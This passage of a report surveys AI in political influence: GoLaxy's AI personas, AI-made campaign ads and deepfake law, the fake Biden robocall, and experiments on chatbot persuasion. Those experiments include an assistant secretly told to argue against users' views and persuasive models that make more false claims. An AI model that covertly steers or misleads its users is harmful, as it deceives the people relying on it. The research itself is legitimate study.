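The most ambitious claims concern GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2010. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University made public a cache of its internal documents. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) explains that the company collects social media data, profiles individual users and then engages them through AI personas that adapt to each target. *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese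 propaganda* (DiMolfetta) reports that the documents include profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. Defense One (2025) reports that GoLaxy has run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and that nobody has publicly confirmed direct control by the Chinese government.

In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the two researchers conceded that earlier, cruder operations probably had limited impact, but argued that "those days are over". Like Cambridge Analytica's files, GoLaxy's documents are better evidence of what the company collected and wanted to sell than of what it achieved. According to the New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database, the firm advertises data analysis in public but made its larger claims about reshaping opinion in private. Nobody has published a measurement of how GoLaxy's targets responded.

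The public record up to late 2026 shows growth in output but no comparable growth in reach. AI has made text, images and translation almost free, but an operator still needs accounts that real people follow, and neither Stoic's comments nor the French websites attracted many real readers. The record is seriously incomplete, however, because OpenAI can observe only people who use its own models, and it has reported that Chinese operators favour open models they can run themselves. A persona that talks privately with a few well-chosen people would also be hard for investigators to spot.

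### Takedowns, sanctions and the firms

The platforms have responded mainly by removing accounts. Facebook and Twitter announced the removal of more than 317,000 accounts, pages and groups between January 2019 and November 2020, about 294,000 of them on Twitter. Operators lose accounts and followers that may have taken years to build, but removal does not put them out of business. The Chinese staff whom OpenAI banned had prepared for removal by creating backup accounts and keeping their activities separate.

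Firms can also appear to close but keep operating. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (2026) describes more than 400 accounts that sided with the chipmaker Nvidia in arguments over selling AI chips to China. It traces them to an Israeli operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia said it had tried and failed to find the source of the accounts, and the client remains unknown.

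Governments have used criminal charges and sanctions, mostly against Russians. In February 2018 American prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency, two related companies and 13 people, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on the agency the next month. The 13 people were in Russia, where American courts could not reach them, and prosecutors dropped the case against the two related companies in 2020. The European Union in 2023 and the United States in 2024 imposed sanctions on the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that had helped run fake copies of Western news sites. Sanctions can freeze a firm's foreign assets and deter its suppliers, but they threaten a company much less when its main client is its own government.

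Commercial firms in friendly countries have faced less pressure. Viginum thinks BlackCore, an Israeli company with no legal registration, was probably behind the French campaign, though it could not establish exactly who did what. BlackCore did not answer questions from Reuters, and its website and LinkedIn page disappeared. Viginum also suspects BlackCore of interfering in elections in New York City and Scotland and of operating in Angola and Togo. TRT World's *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections* reports that France asked Israel to help identify who had hired the firm.

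Few laws deal with the sale of fake support. Since July 2019, California has banned using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law came ten years after the first contracts in the Oxford inventory and does not cover paid humans. Britain's National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to interfere in politics for a foreign power, including by hiding one's identity, but it does not cover firms working for domestic clients. In October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule took effect that bans selling or buying fake followers and views, but only when the buyer uses them to exaggerate their own importance for a commercial purpose. American regulators set stricter rules for commercial use than for political use, as they did with telephone calls and email.

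## AI-generated ads and voices, 2023 to 2026

Campaigns that advertise under their own names adopted AI as quickly as covert operators did. In April 2023, less than a year after image generators became widely available, the Republican National Committee answered Joe Biden's re-election announcement with an online ad made of AI images. It showed an imagined second term that included a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That July, Never Back Down, a group supporting Ron DeSantis for president, ran a television ad in which an AI copy of Donald Trump's voice read one of his social media posts. Since then, AI use has spread much further in consultants' office work than in the ads voters see.

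### What consultants use AI for

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the industry's trade association, has surveyed its members about AI twice. *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025) reports responses from 200 consultants in April and May 2025. A follow-up of the same title (2026) reports responses from 213 in March 2026.

| Use of AI for work | 2025 (percent) | 2026 (percent) |
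|---|---|---|
| At least weekly, all consultants | 59 | 83 |
| Daily, all consultants | 34 | 57 |
| Daily, Democrats | 28 | 49 |
| Daily, Republicans | 44 | 64 |

Each survey has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so chance can't explain increases this large. A change in the sample might explain a little of the rise, because the 2025 survey included 61 people whose membership had lapsed. Keen users of AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it, which would make both years' figures too high.

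Consultants use AI mostly for ordinary office work. When consultants were asked in 2026 how AI had helped them most, 38 percent chose drafting proposals, presentations and other internal documents, 37 percent chose summarising research, news or transcripts (up from 24 percent a year earlier), and 34 percent chose brainstorming. Only 20 percent chose writing emails, texts and fundraising appeals, and 16 percent chose making videos, graphics or other creative content. The figure for emails, texts and appeals was 26 percent in 2025, but a fall that small could be due to chance.

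Only 13 percent of consultants actively used agentic tools, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and another 26 percent had experimented with them. Among firms with more than 25 employees, 61 percent paid for company-wide or custom AI tools, compared with 14 percent of firms with five employees or fewer.

By the spring of 2025, about two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, most consultants were using AI every week. Radio took about eight years to become routine in presidential campaigns, and television took fifteen. But tidying up a proposal with a chatbot is a much smaller step than buying national airtime, because it costs almost nothing and needs nobody's approval.

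Some campaigns are using AI to replace part of their research on voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican operatives who load polls and news stories into MiroFish, a platform that simulates people, to see how opinion might respond to an event such as the end of the Iran war. Software can also predict how voters will respond to an ad, which is faster and cheaper than polling them. A Republican strategist called another tool, which scans social media, "crazy accurate at predicting trends", but this is a customer's impression, and political professionals have a poor record of judging which messages persuade.

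The Democratic fundraising firm Authentic had a worse experience with simulated people. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, reports that the firm created synthetic small donors and sent them fundraising emails to find out which appeals worked best. It shelved the tool because the simulated donors' responses relied on stereotypes about "coastal folks and people of color". Its staff still use AI to draft appeals as soon as news breaks, since a person can check each draft before anyone receives it.

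About 200 Democratic campaigns, down to school board races, also use a tool called CampSight to see what chatbots tell voters about their candidates. It suggests ways to improve the answers, such as publishing full policy proposals on the campaigns' websites. Jordan Haines, an executive at the organisation that runs it, told Shuham that the chatbots' answers influence which positions candidates take and how they write about them.

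In the 2026 survey, 85 percent of consultants said AI had improved their work. They may well be right about their own productivity, but none of these surveys measured whether clients who hired heavy users of AI won more votes, or even paid lower fees.

### From under $50,000 to $187 million

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, has tried to count the AI-made ads that voters saw. It found less than $50,000 of spending on them in the 2024 election cycle. For the 2026 midterms it published several running totals, starting in May with *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and continuing in September with *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the October figures, and *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting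 AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the last total.

| Count | Ads found | Spending | Ads from Republican side (percent) | Ads with an AI disclaimer (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70 | 48 |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80 | 31 |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | 81 | 27 |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90 | not given |

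Political advertisers spent more than $12 billion over the whole cycle, so the ads Wesleyan identified made up at most 1.6 percent of the total. The true share could be higher, because Wesleyan's researchers must miss many uses of AI that leave no visible trace, or lower, because they count the full amount spent on an ad even if AI made only a small part of it. The uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage of a handshake to copying a candidate's likeness (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

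The growth since 2024 is harder to judge than the total. The increase from $50,000 to $187 million is more than 3,700-fold, but the researchers were looking much harder in 2026. In May, they called their count "a new line of analysis". It relied on news reports, disclaimers and spotting obvious deepfakes, and their coders had only just begun to look for AI in the ads themselves. By September, the coders were flagging suspected AI ads, and the team was adding those it could confirm. Some of the 131 ads added over the summer may therefore be older ones that the first search missed.

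The 2024 figure is probably much too low. Politico reported in 2023 that Never Back Down planned to spend at least $1 million on its ad with Trump's cloned voice. If it did, that ad alone cost twenty times the total Wesleyan found for the cycle, though the count may have left out presidential primaries. If the true figure for 2024 was $2 million, spending would still have risen about 90 times.

Part of the increase during 2026 follows the election calendar. Wesleyan Media Project (2026) found that ads for Senate races alone cost almost $500 million between 8 and 27 September. Spending on AI ads would have risen that autumn even if their share of all advertising had stayed the same. But 20 of the first 33 AI ads had premiered since the start of April, which suggests that campaigns were adopting the technology quickly that spring.

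Better tracking also affects the figures on disclaimers. A search for labels finds labelled ads first, so the drop from 48 to 27 percent suggests that the May figure was too high. It does not show that advertisers became more secretive. The October figure is probably too high as well, because researchers are most likely to miss ads with no label and no obvious signs of fakery.

The last Republican share in the table is doubtful too. As of mid-October, about 178 of the 220 ads came from the Republican side. To raise that share from 81 to 90 percent, Republicans would have had to release almost 200 more AI ads in three weeks while nobody else released any. The 90 percent is more likely their share of spending, which was already 88 percent in October.

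On either measure, the gap between the parties is very wide, much wider than the gap in consultants' private use. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to accept AI ads because leaders such as Trump had been so enthusiastic about the technology. Many Democrats also decided against making them. In its AI course, the National Democratic Training Committee advises candidates against making fake videos of opponents, and the ad firm GMMB asks clients whether obvious AI would undercut their message. These Democrats seem to have held back partly on principle and partly because they thought voters might dislike the ads.

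### The ads against James Talarico

The best-known AI ads of 2026 attacked James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. An ad from his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. Other ads portrayed him as advocating sex-change surgery for children.

Talarico made the ads themselves an issue. In a reply ad that Shuham describes, Talarico walked through a dim warehouse full of television sets playing the attacks. He denied supporting surgery for children or belonging to the Chinese Communist Party, and said he did not need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another of his ads accused Paxton of selling out Texas to data centres and carried the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI".

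A survey of 1,568 likely voters by the AAPC's foundation supported his strategists. In it, 95 percent thought it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they had never said. About nine in ten called it "completely unacceptable" whether or not the video carried a label. But people can disapprove of an ad and still remember its accusation, so the survey does not show that such ads fail.

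Talarico won, and Republicans lost many other races that November. The headline of Javaid (2026) gives the common verdict: *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican strategists argued instead that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try.

The results cannot show whether the AI ads worked, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without them. Republicans ran most of the AI ads in a year when voters turned against the party generally. A simple comparison would therefore show AI advertisers losing many races even if every ad had gained them votes. Campaigns also spend most where they are in trouble, which makes heavy advertising look even less effective.

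Advertisers spent over $112 million on the Texas race between 8 and 27 September, and outside groups paid for 82.5 percent of that. Paxton's own campaign bought almost nothing, apart from about $800,000 of ads with the Republican Party. With so much other advertising, it would be impossible to isolate the effect of a few AI ads from one election result.

Even if AI ads worked as well as ordinary ones, their effect would have been too small to notice. At the rate found for past Senate races, an advantage of 1,000 ads would add about half a percentage point to a candidate's vote share. Talarico's replies may have cancelled some of that, or even given him a net gain. Since he won anyway, it is reasonable to conclude that the AI ads didn't decide the Texas race. Showing that they didn't sway voters would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them.

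### Experiments on deepfakes and labels

Experiments have compared deepfakes with other media, though mostly in surveys instead of real campaigns. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested fake scandals about the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. Some participants saw a deepfake video, while others heard an audio recording or read about the same invented event. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, about the same share as those who heard the audio or read the text.

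The experiments took place in 2020, and deepfakes have improved a lot since then. The improvement may matter less than it seems, because if a few lines of text could deceive as many people as a video, the video's technical quality probably did not limit belief. Participants' existing views of the politician mattered in every format. A better deepfake might still persuade people who would not trust a written report, or spread further because it is more entertaining. The experiments did not measure how widely people shared the material.

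In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol describe three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence, but many people who believed them still relied on the video when they judged whether the person was guilty.

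Psychologists had already found that corrected falsehoods in text often keep influencing people. So a viewer of a political ad may know that Talarico never took a crayon to a Bible and still come away with a vague sense that he disrespects religion. But the participants knew almost nothing else about the person confessing. A voter who has seen a candidate in dozens of ads and news reports has much more information to weigh against a single fake.

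Labels on AI images reduce belief in false claims. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans, who saw misleading AI-made images presented as social media posts. Some labels explained how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. Every label lowered belief in the claim, but those that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would like or share the post.

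Written arguments gave a different result. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds.

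These two results are compatible. A photograph is evidence that something happened, so learning that software made it removes the reason to believe it. But learning that AI wrote an argument about paying athletes doesn't change how strong the argument is. A disclosure law should therefore work better against a fabricated event than against a well-written AI script.

A label can also hurt the advertiser who uses it. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that AI disclaimers on ads for fictional candidates made viewers think less of the candidate behind the ad, particularly when the ad attacked an opponent. If that holds in real races, campaigns that disclose their use of AI will be at a disadvantage to those that hide it, and voluntary labeling will tend to fail.

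Ridout worries more broadly that voters will respond to fakes by believing nothing. There is some evidence that politicians can exploit such doubt. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno told more than 15,000 Americans about real political scandals. Politicians who falsely dismissed the story as misinformation regained some support among people who had read about it, but little among those who had seen the offence on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so the excuse may work better now.

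None of these studies followed people to a real election. They give good reason to think that a deepfake can damage someone's reputation even after viewers learn the truth, but no evidence that it has a special power over voters. A forecaster could reasonably start by assuming that an AI attack ad moves about as many votes as an ordinary one, and allow for rare cases in which a believable fake appears too late for the victim to reply.

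### Companies use AI to make cheaper ads

Commercial advertisers adopted AI production faster than political campaigns did. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group for the online ad industry, reported in July 2025 that 86 percent of the ad buyers it surveyed were using generative AI to make video ads or planned to. They expected about 40 percent of video ads in 2026 to involve it. This forecast came from an industry with an interest in the technology and included ads that AI had only helped to edit, but it is far above the 1.6 percent found in politics.

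Much of the growth came from tools that platforms built into their advertising systems. Meta said in early 2025 that over 4 million advertisers were using at least one of its generative AI tools, up from 1 million six months earlier. A small shop can use these tools to produce several backgrounds or versions of the text for one ad without hiring anyone.

Some larger companies have also used AI for prominent campaigns. Kalshi, a prediction market, ran a surreal AI-made commercial during the 2025 NBA finals that reportedly cost about $2,000. Coca-Cola remade its Christmas lorry ad with AI in 2024. Many artists and viewers mocked it online, but the research firm System1 gave it a top score after testing it on ordinary viewers, and Coca-Cola used AI again the following year. System1 measured viewers' feelings rather than sales, and established brands gain little from most of their television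 ads. The main commercial benefit of AI so far is lower cost.

That benefit is smaller for a large political campaign. In Wesleyan's October count, spending averaged about $620,000 per AI ad ($137 million divided by 220), so saving $50,000 on filming would cut the total cost by about 7 percent. AI can also give a campaign footage it could not film, such as its opponent saying or doing something embarrassing. This may partly explain why attacks on opponents became the most controversial use in politics, while companies mostly used AI to show their own products.

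Consultants are much more likely to accept AI-generated ads when the campaign discloses the use of AI. In 2025, 58 percent considered it ethical to make a complete ad with AI if the campaign disclosed this, but only 14 percent did if it was not disclosed. Support also fell when the ad reproduced a real person. In the 2026 survey, 48 percent accepted AI audio of a candidate reading his or her own printed words with a disclosure, and 14 percent without one. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee had used almost exactly this method in October 2025, in a labelled deepfake of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, speaking a sentence he had given to a newspaper.

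### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered the phone and heard what sounded like Joe Biden. The voice used one of his favourite words, "malarkey", and told Democrats to save their votes for November, although people who vote in the primary can also vote in the general election. Caller ID falsely showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

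Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording from Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, for $150. Carpenter said he made it in less than 20 minutes with commercial voice-cloning software. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents, but Phillips's campaign denied involvement. Kramer later said he had arranged the calls on his own to alert people to the dangers of AI.

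Investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received a call. Biden was not on the ballot because of a dispute over the primary's date, but he won as a write-in candidate with about 64 percent of the vote. If the call had kept 5 percent of 25,000 recipients home, he would have lost 1,250 votes, about 1 percent of the roughly 120,000 cast. That estimate is probably too high, since recorded calls have little effect in most experiments.

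On 8 February 2024, only 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 telephone law, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's consent. That September it fined Kramer $6 million. The fine was for the false caller ID, though, so the FCC could have imposed it even if a human impressionist had recorded the message. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

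New Hampshire also brought criminal charges against Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, and that he had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden had not entered. A jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine.

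The case therefore produced a rule quickly, but punishment was much less certain. The rule is still useful because most companies that carry calls want to keep their licences and will refuse plainly illegal business. Someone willing to hide the source of a call has less reason to worry about the rule.

### Deepfake laws in the states and in court

Some states had passed laws on election deepfakes before any major American campaign used one. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to create and publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to deceive people and either influence the result or injure a candidate. California passed a civil law the same year. In May 2023, a month after the Republicans' AI ad about Biden, Minnesota made it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent in order to influence an election. Lawmakers in these states acted on a prediction, so the regulatory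 lag was zero or negative.

By October 2026, 30 states required some kind of disclaimer on AI content in political ads, according to Greenwood. Few advertisers used one. State laws "haven't stopped a lack of disclosure", according to the headline of *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026). In the AAPC's 2026 survey, most consultants knew about such laws or proposals, but most had not changed how they worked.

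Not all of the 73 percent of AI ads without disclaimers broke the law. Some ran in states with no disclaimer law, and many state laws cover only realistic fakes of real people or apply only shortly before an election. An ad with an AI-made handshake may be legal without a label. Enforcement is also slow, so an ad can finish a two-week run before a court decides whether it was deceptive.

The most serious legal obstacle is the constitutional protection of political speech. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative videos, published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws that Kohls immediately challenged in court. One restricted deceptive election content in the months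 around a vote, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it.

In August 2025, a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both laws. He ruled that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He found that the other law violated free speech because the state could have used less restrictive remedies, such as answering false videos with true information. In 2024, he had already objected that the label this second law required for parody would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video.

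Minnesota's law has lasted longer, but mostly for procedural reasons. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked the courts to suspend it. A federal appeals court refused in August 2025, because the law did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies and Franson had waited too long to sue. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional. X had filed a separate challenge that April. (In the first case, the judge threw out a statement from the state's expert on misinformation, because it cited articles that did not exist. He had used AI to help write it.)

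Narrow laws are more likely to survive legal challenges. A rule against lying about the date of an election, or a requirement for a small label on realistic fakes, restricts much less speech than a ban on anything deceptive. But narrow laws leave out much of what worried people in 2026. The crayon ad did not mislead anyone about how to vote, and a label might not have removed the impression it left.

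As of September 2026, more than three years after the first major-party ad to use AI, federal law did not generally require political ads to label AI content. Senators of both parties introduced a bill against deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates in 2023, but Congress did not pass it. In July 2024 the FCC proposed making broadcasters announce when a political ad contained AI, but it never adopted the rule. The FEC decided in September 2024 not to write new rules, saying only that its existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies whatever technology someone uses.

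Under older broadcasting law, stations may not censor a candidate's own ads, so they generally have to air even a deepfake if a legally qualified candidate pays for it. They can refuse ads from outside groups, which supplied most of the advertising in Texas, and they risk a defamation suit if they air a false one. They therefore have some reason to check these ads, although refusing them means losing revenue.

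Companies face somewhat different rules. In December 2025, New York passed a law requiring advertisers to disclose when a commercial contains a "synthetic performer", an AI-made person who is not recognisable as anyone real. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. In a 2026 AAPC survey, 67 percent of political consultants, including 53 percent of Republican consultants, wanted more government regulation of AI in campaigns. They disagreed about who should write it, and 49 percent preferred to leave standards to their own industry or to individual campaigns.

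## AI chatbots as persuaders

A chatbot can answer a person's objections, which an attack ad cannot do even if it is made with AI. When researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, the conversation typically moves their opinions by about 10 percentage points. However, few people have such conversations in everyday life, and an eight-week field trial in 2026 found a far smaller effect.

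### What a conversation adds to a message

A chatbot can reply to the objections a user raises, which the writer of a leaflet has to guess in advance. A conversation can also include more facts than a leaflet, and people who have to type answers are likely to pay attention for longer.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the combined effect of these advantages. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Some then read a 200-word argument by one of OpenAI's models, while others discussed the statement with the same model. The argument moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. But conversations in the experiments averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so part of the conversation's larger effect may come from the extra text and time. *Testing theories of political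 persuasion using AI*, a smaller American study, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They paid the debaters to research their topics and offered prizes for changing the most minds. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

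The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its advantage disappeared. It did as well as debaters who had practised against the full-speed version (a difference of 0.0 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI could still answer objections, and people talked to it for as many turns, but it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. AI's advantage over skilled people therefore seems to come mainly from giving more information, not from unusual rhetorical skill. People also enjoyed the slower conversations less, which may explain part of the drop in persuasiveness.

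### Training, prompts and personal data

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, also tested what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. The average combination of model and instructions moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much various changes added.

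| Change | Extra effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

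The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their *post-training*, the training that turns a model into a usable product after it has learned from huge amounts of text. Post-training therefore made more difference than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The software that picked replies is a cheaper kind of post-training. The researchers used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A covert influence firm would therefore not need a leading AI company's permission to build a persuasive chatbot.

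Personal data helped very little, as in the earlier experiments on AI microtargeting.

The more persuasive chatbots were less accurate. Across the conversations, 81 percent of the AI's checkable claims were accurate, but the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when its instructions stressed facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, but nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

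When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A likelier explanation for the persuasive models' false claims is that a model makes more mistakes when it has to produce many claims.

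*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) replicated the large effects but not the benefit of stressing facts. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, telling chatbots to use facts gave no overall advantage, and it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Newer chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. In the team's previous study, older models had only matched such videos. The newer models may be better persuaders, but they also wrote more than twice as many words per conversation.

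### Candidates in three countries

Changing someone's vote is harder than changing their view of a policy they have barely considered. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates, then compared people who had heard opposite cases.

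In the United States, an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. An AI supporting Donald Trump had a smaller effect on Harris voters. In Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points. Americans already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. This probably explains some of the difference, since television ads also have the smallest effect in presidential races.

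About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which would be a little over one point for the American result. This is still more than the roughly zero effect of ordinary campaign contact late in a general election, but the people in this experiment had agreed to the conversation. They also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although they were instructed to be truthful.

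### Petitions, donations and fading effects

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots can get people to act. After talking to an AI about a cause, British adults could sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, the conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

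The chatbot versions that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. The version that concentrated on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

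The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause, and the effect on opinions was mostly among those who did not. Mail, telephone calls and email also did more to mobilise a campaign's supporters than to convert its opponents. A chatbot may likewise be most useful for asking sympathetic people to donate or vote.

AI also did better than professional fundraisers. In the study with the debaters, people who had chatted by text about Save the Children could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. But the fundraisers were canvassers, who are skilled at talking to people and here had to type, so the result is little evidence of who would raise more on a doorstep.

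The same study has the longest follow-up so far. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered people a new chance to give. A campaign that persuades someone in January can't count on much of the effect lasting until November.

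### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot about a subject the researchers had chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built an AI assistant with web search and a phone app, and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for their own tasks.

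After four weeks, the researchers randomly chose some users for hidden persuasion. They instructed those users' assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The other users had an ordinary assistant. Eight weeks later, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

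The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a more precise scale combining three questions, the hidden effect was 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Even on this scale, the hidden effect was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction.

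One reason is that basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, the assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users assigned to hidden persuasion never saw it mentioned.

The rarity of the hidden arguments can't fully explain their small effect, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received at least one because of the experiment. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect had time to fade before the researchers measured it, whereas they measured the open conversation's effect immediately. The gap between 1 point and 21 therefore overstates how much less persuasive the hidden method was when people read the arguments.

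Users who received hidden persuasion also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Perceived bias could make an assistant less persuasive as well as drive away customers. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased.

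A company determined to influence its users could do more than Velez and colleagues, who used deliberately cautious instructions and did not train a model to persuade. But stronger arguments on more subjects would be easier for users and outside auditors to notice. The trial also concerned an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so the effect on a presidential vote would probably be even smaller.

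People sometimes raise politics themselves, which removes the need for stealth. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026. About 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. So many people use chatbots that even a small share could be a large number. The New Republic describes a Californian who gave Claude his ballot and asked which candidates fitted his values, and a man in Baltimore who cut his research from about 20 hours to one.

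Velez and colleagues expect such users to be hard to influence, since people who discuss politics tend to have firm opinions. This argument is less convincing for someone who photographs a ballot and asks for help with offices they know nothing about. Television ads have their largest effects in races for little-known offices, and an inaccurate or biased chatbot answer may matter most there too.

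### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, calculated what it would cost a campaign to get people to talk. Their basic formula is:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of people reached who change their minds

In their survey experiment, a persuasive video and a chatbot each raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points five weeks later. They assumed that a real video ad would keep only 1 percent of that effect, or 0.05 points, because viewers outside a survey pay less attention. At $50 per thousand showings, a price that campaign practitioners gave for unskippable YouTube ads in 2024, each showing costs 5 cents. The cost per persuaded voter is therefore:

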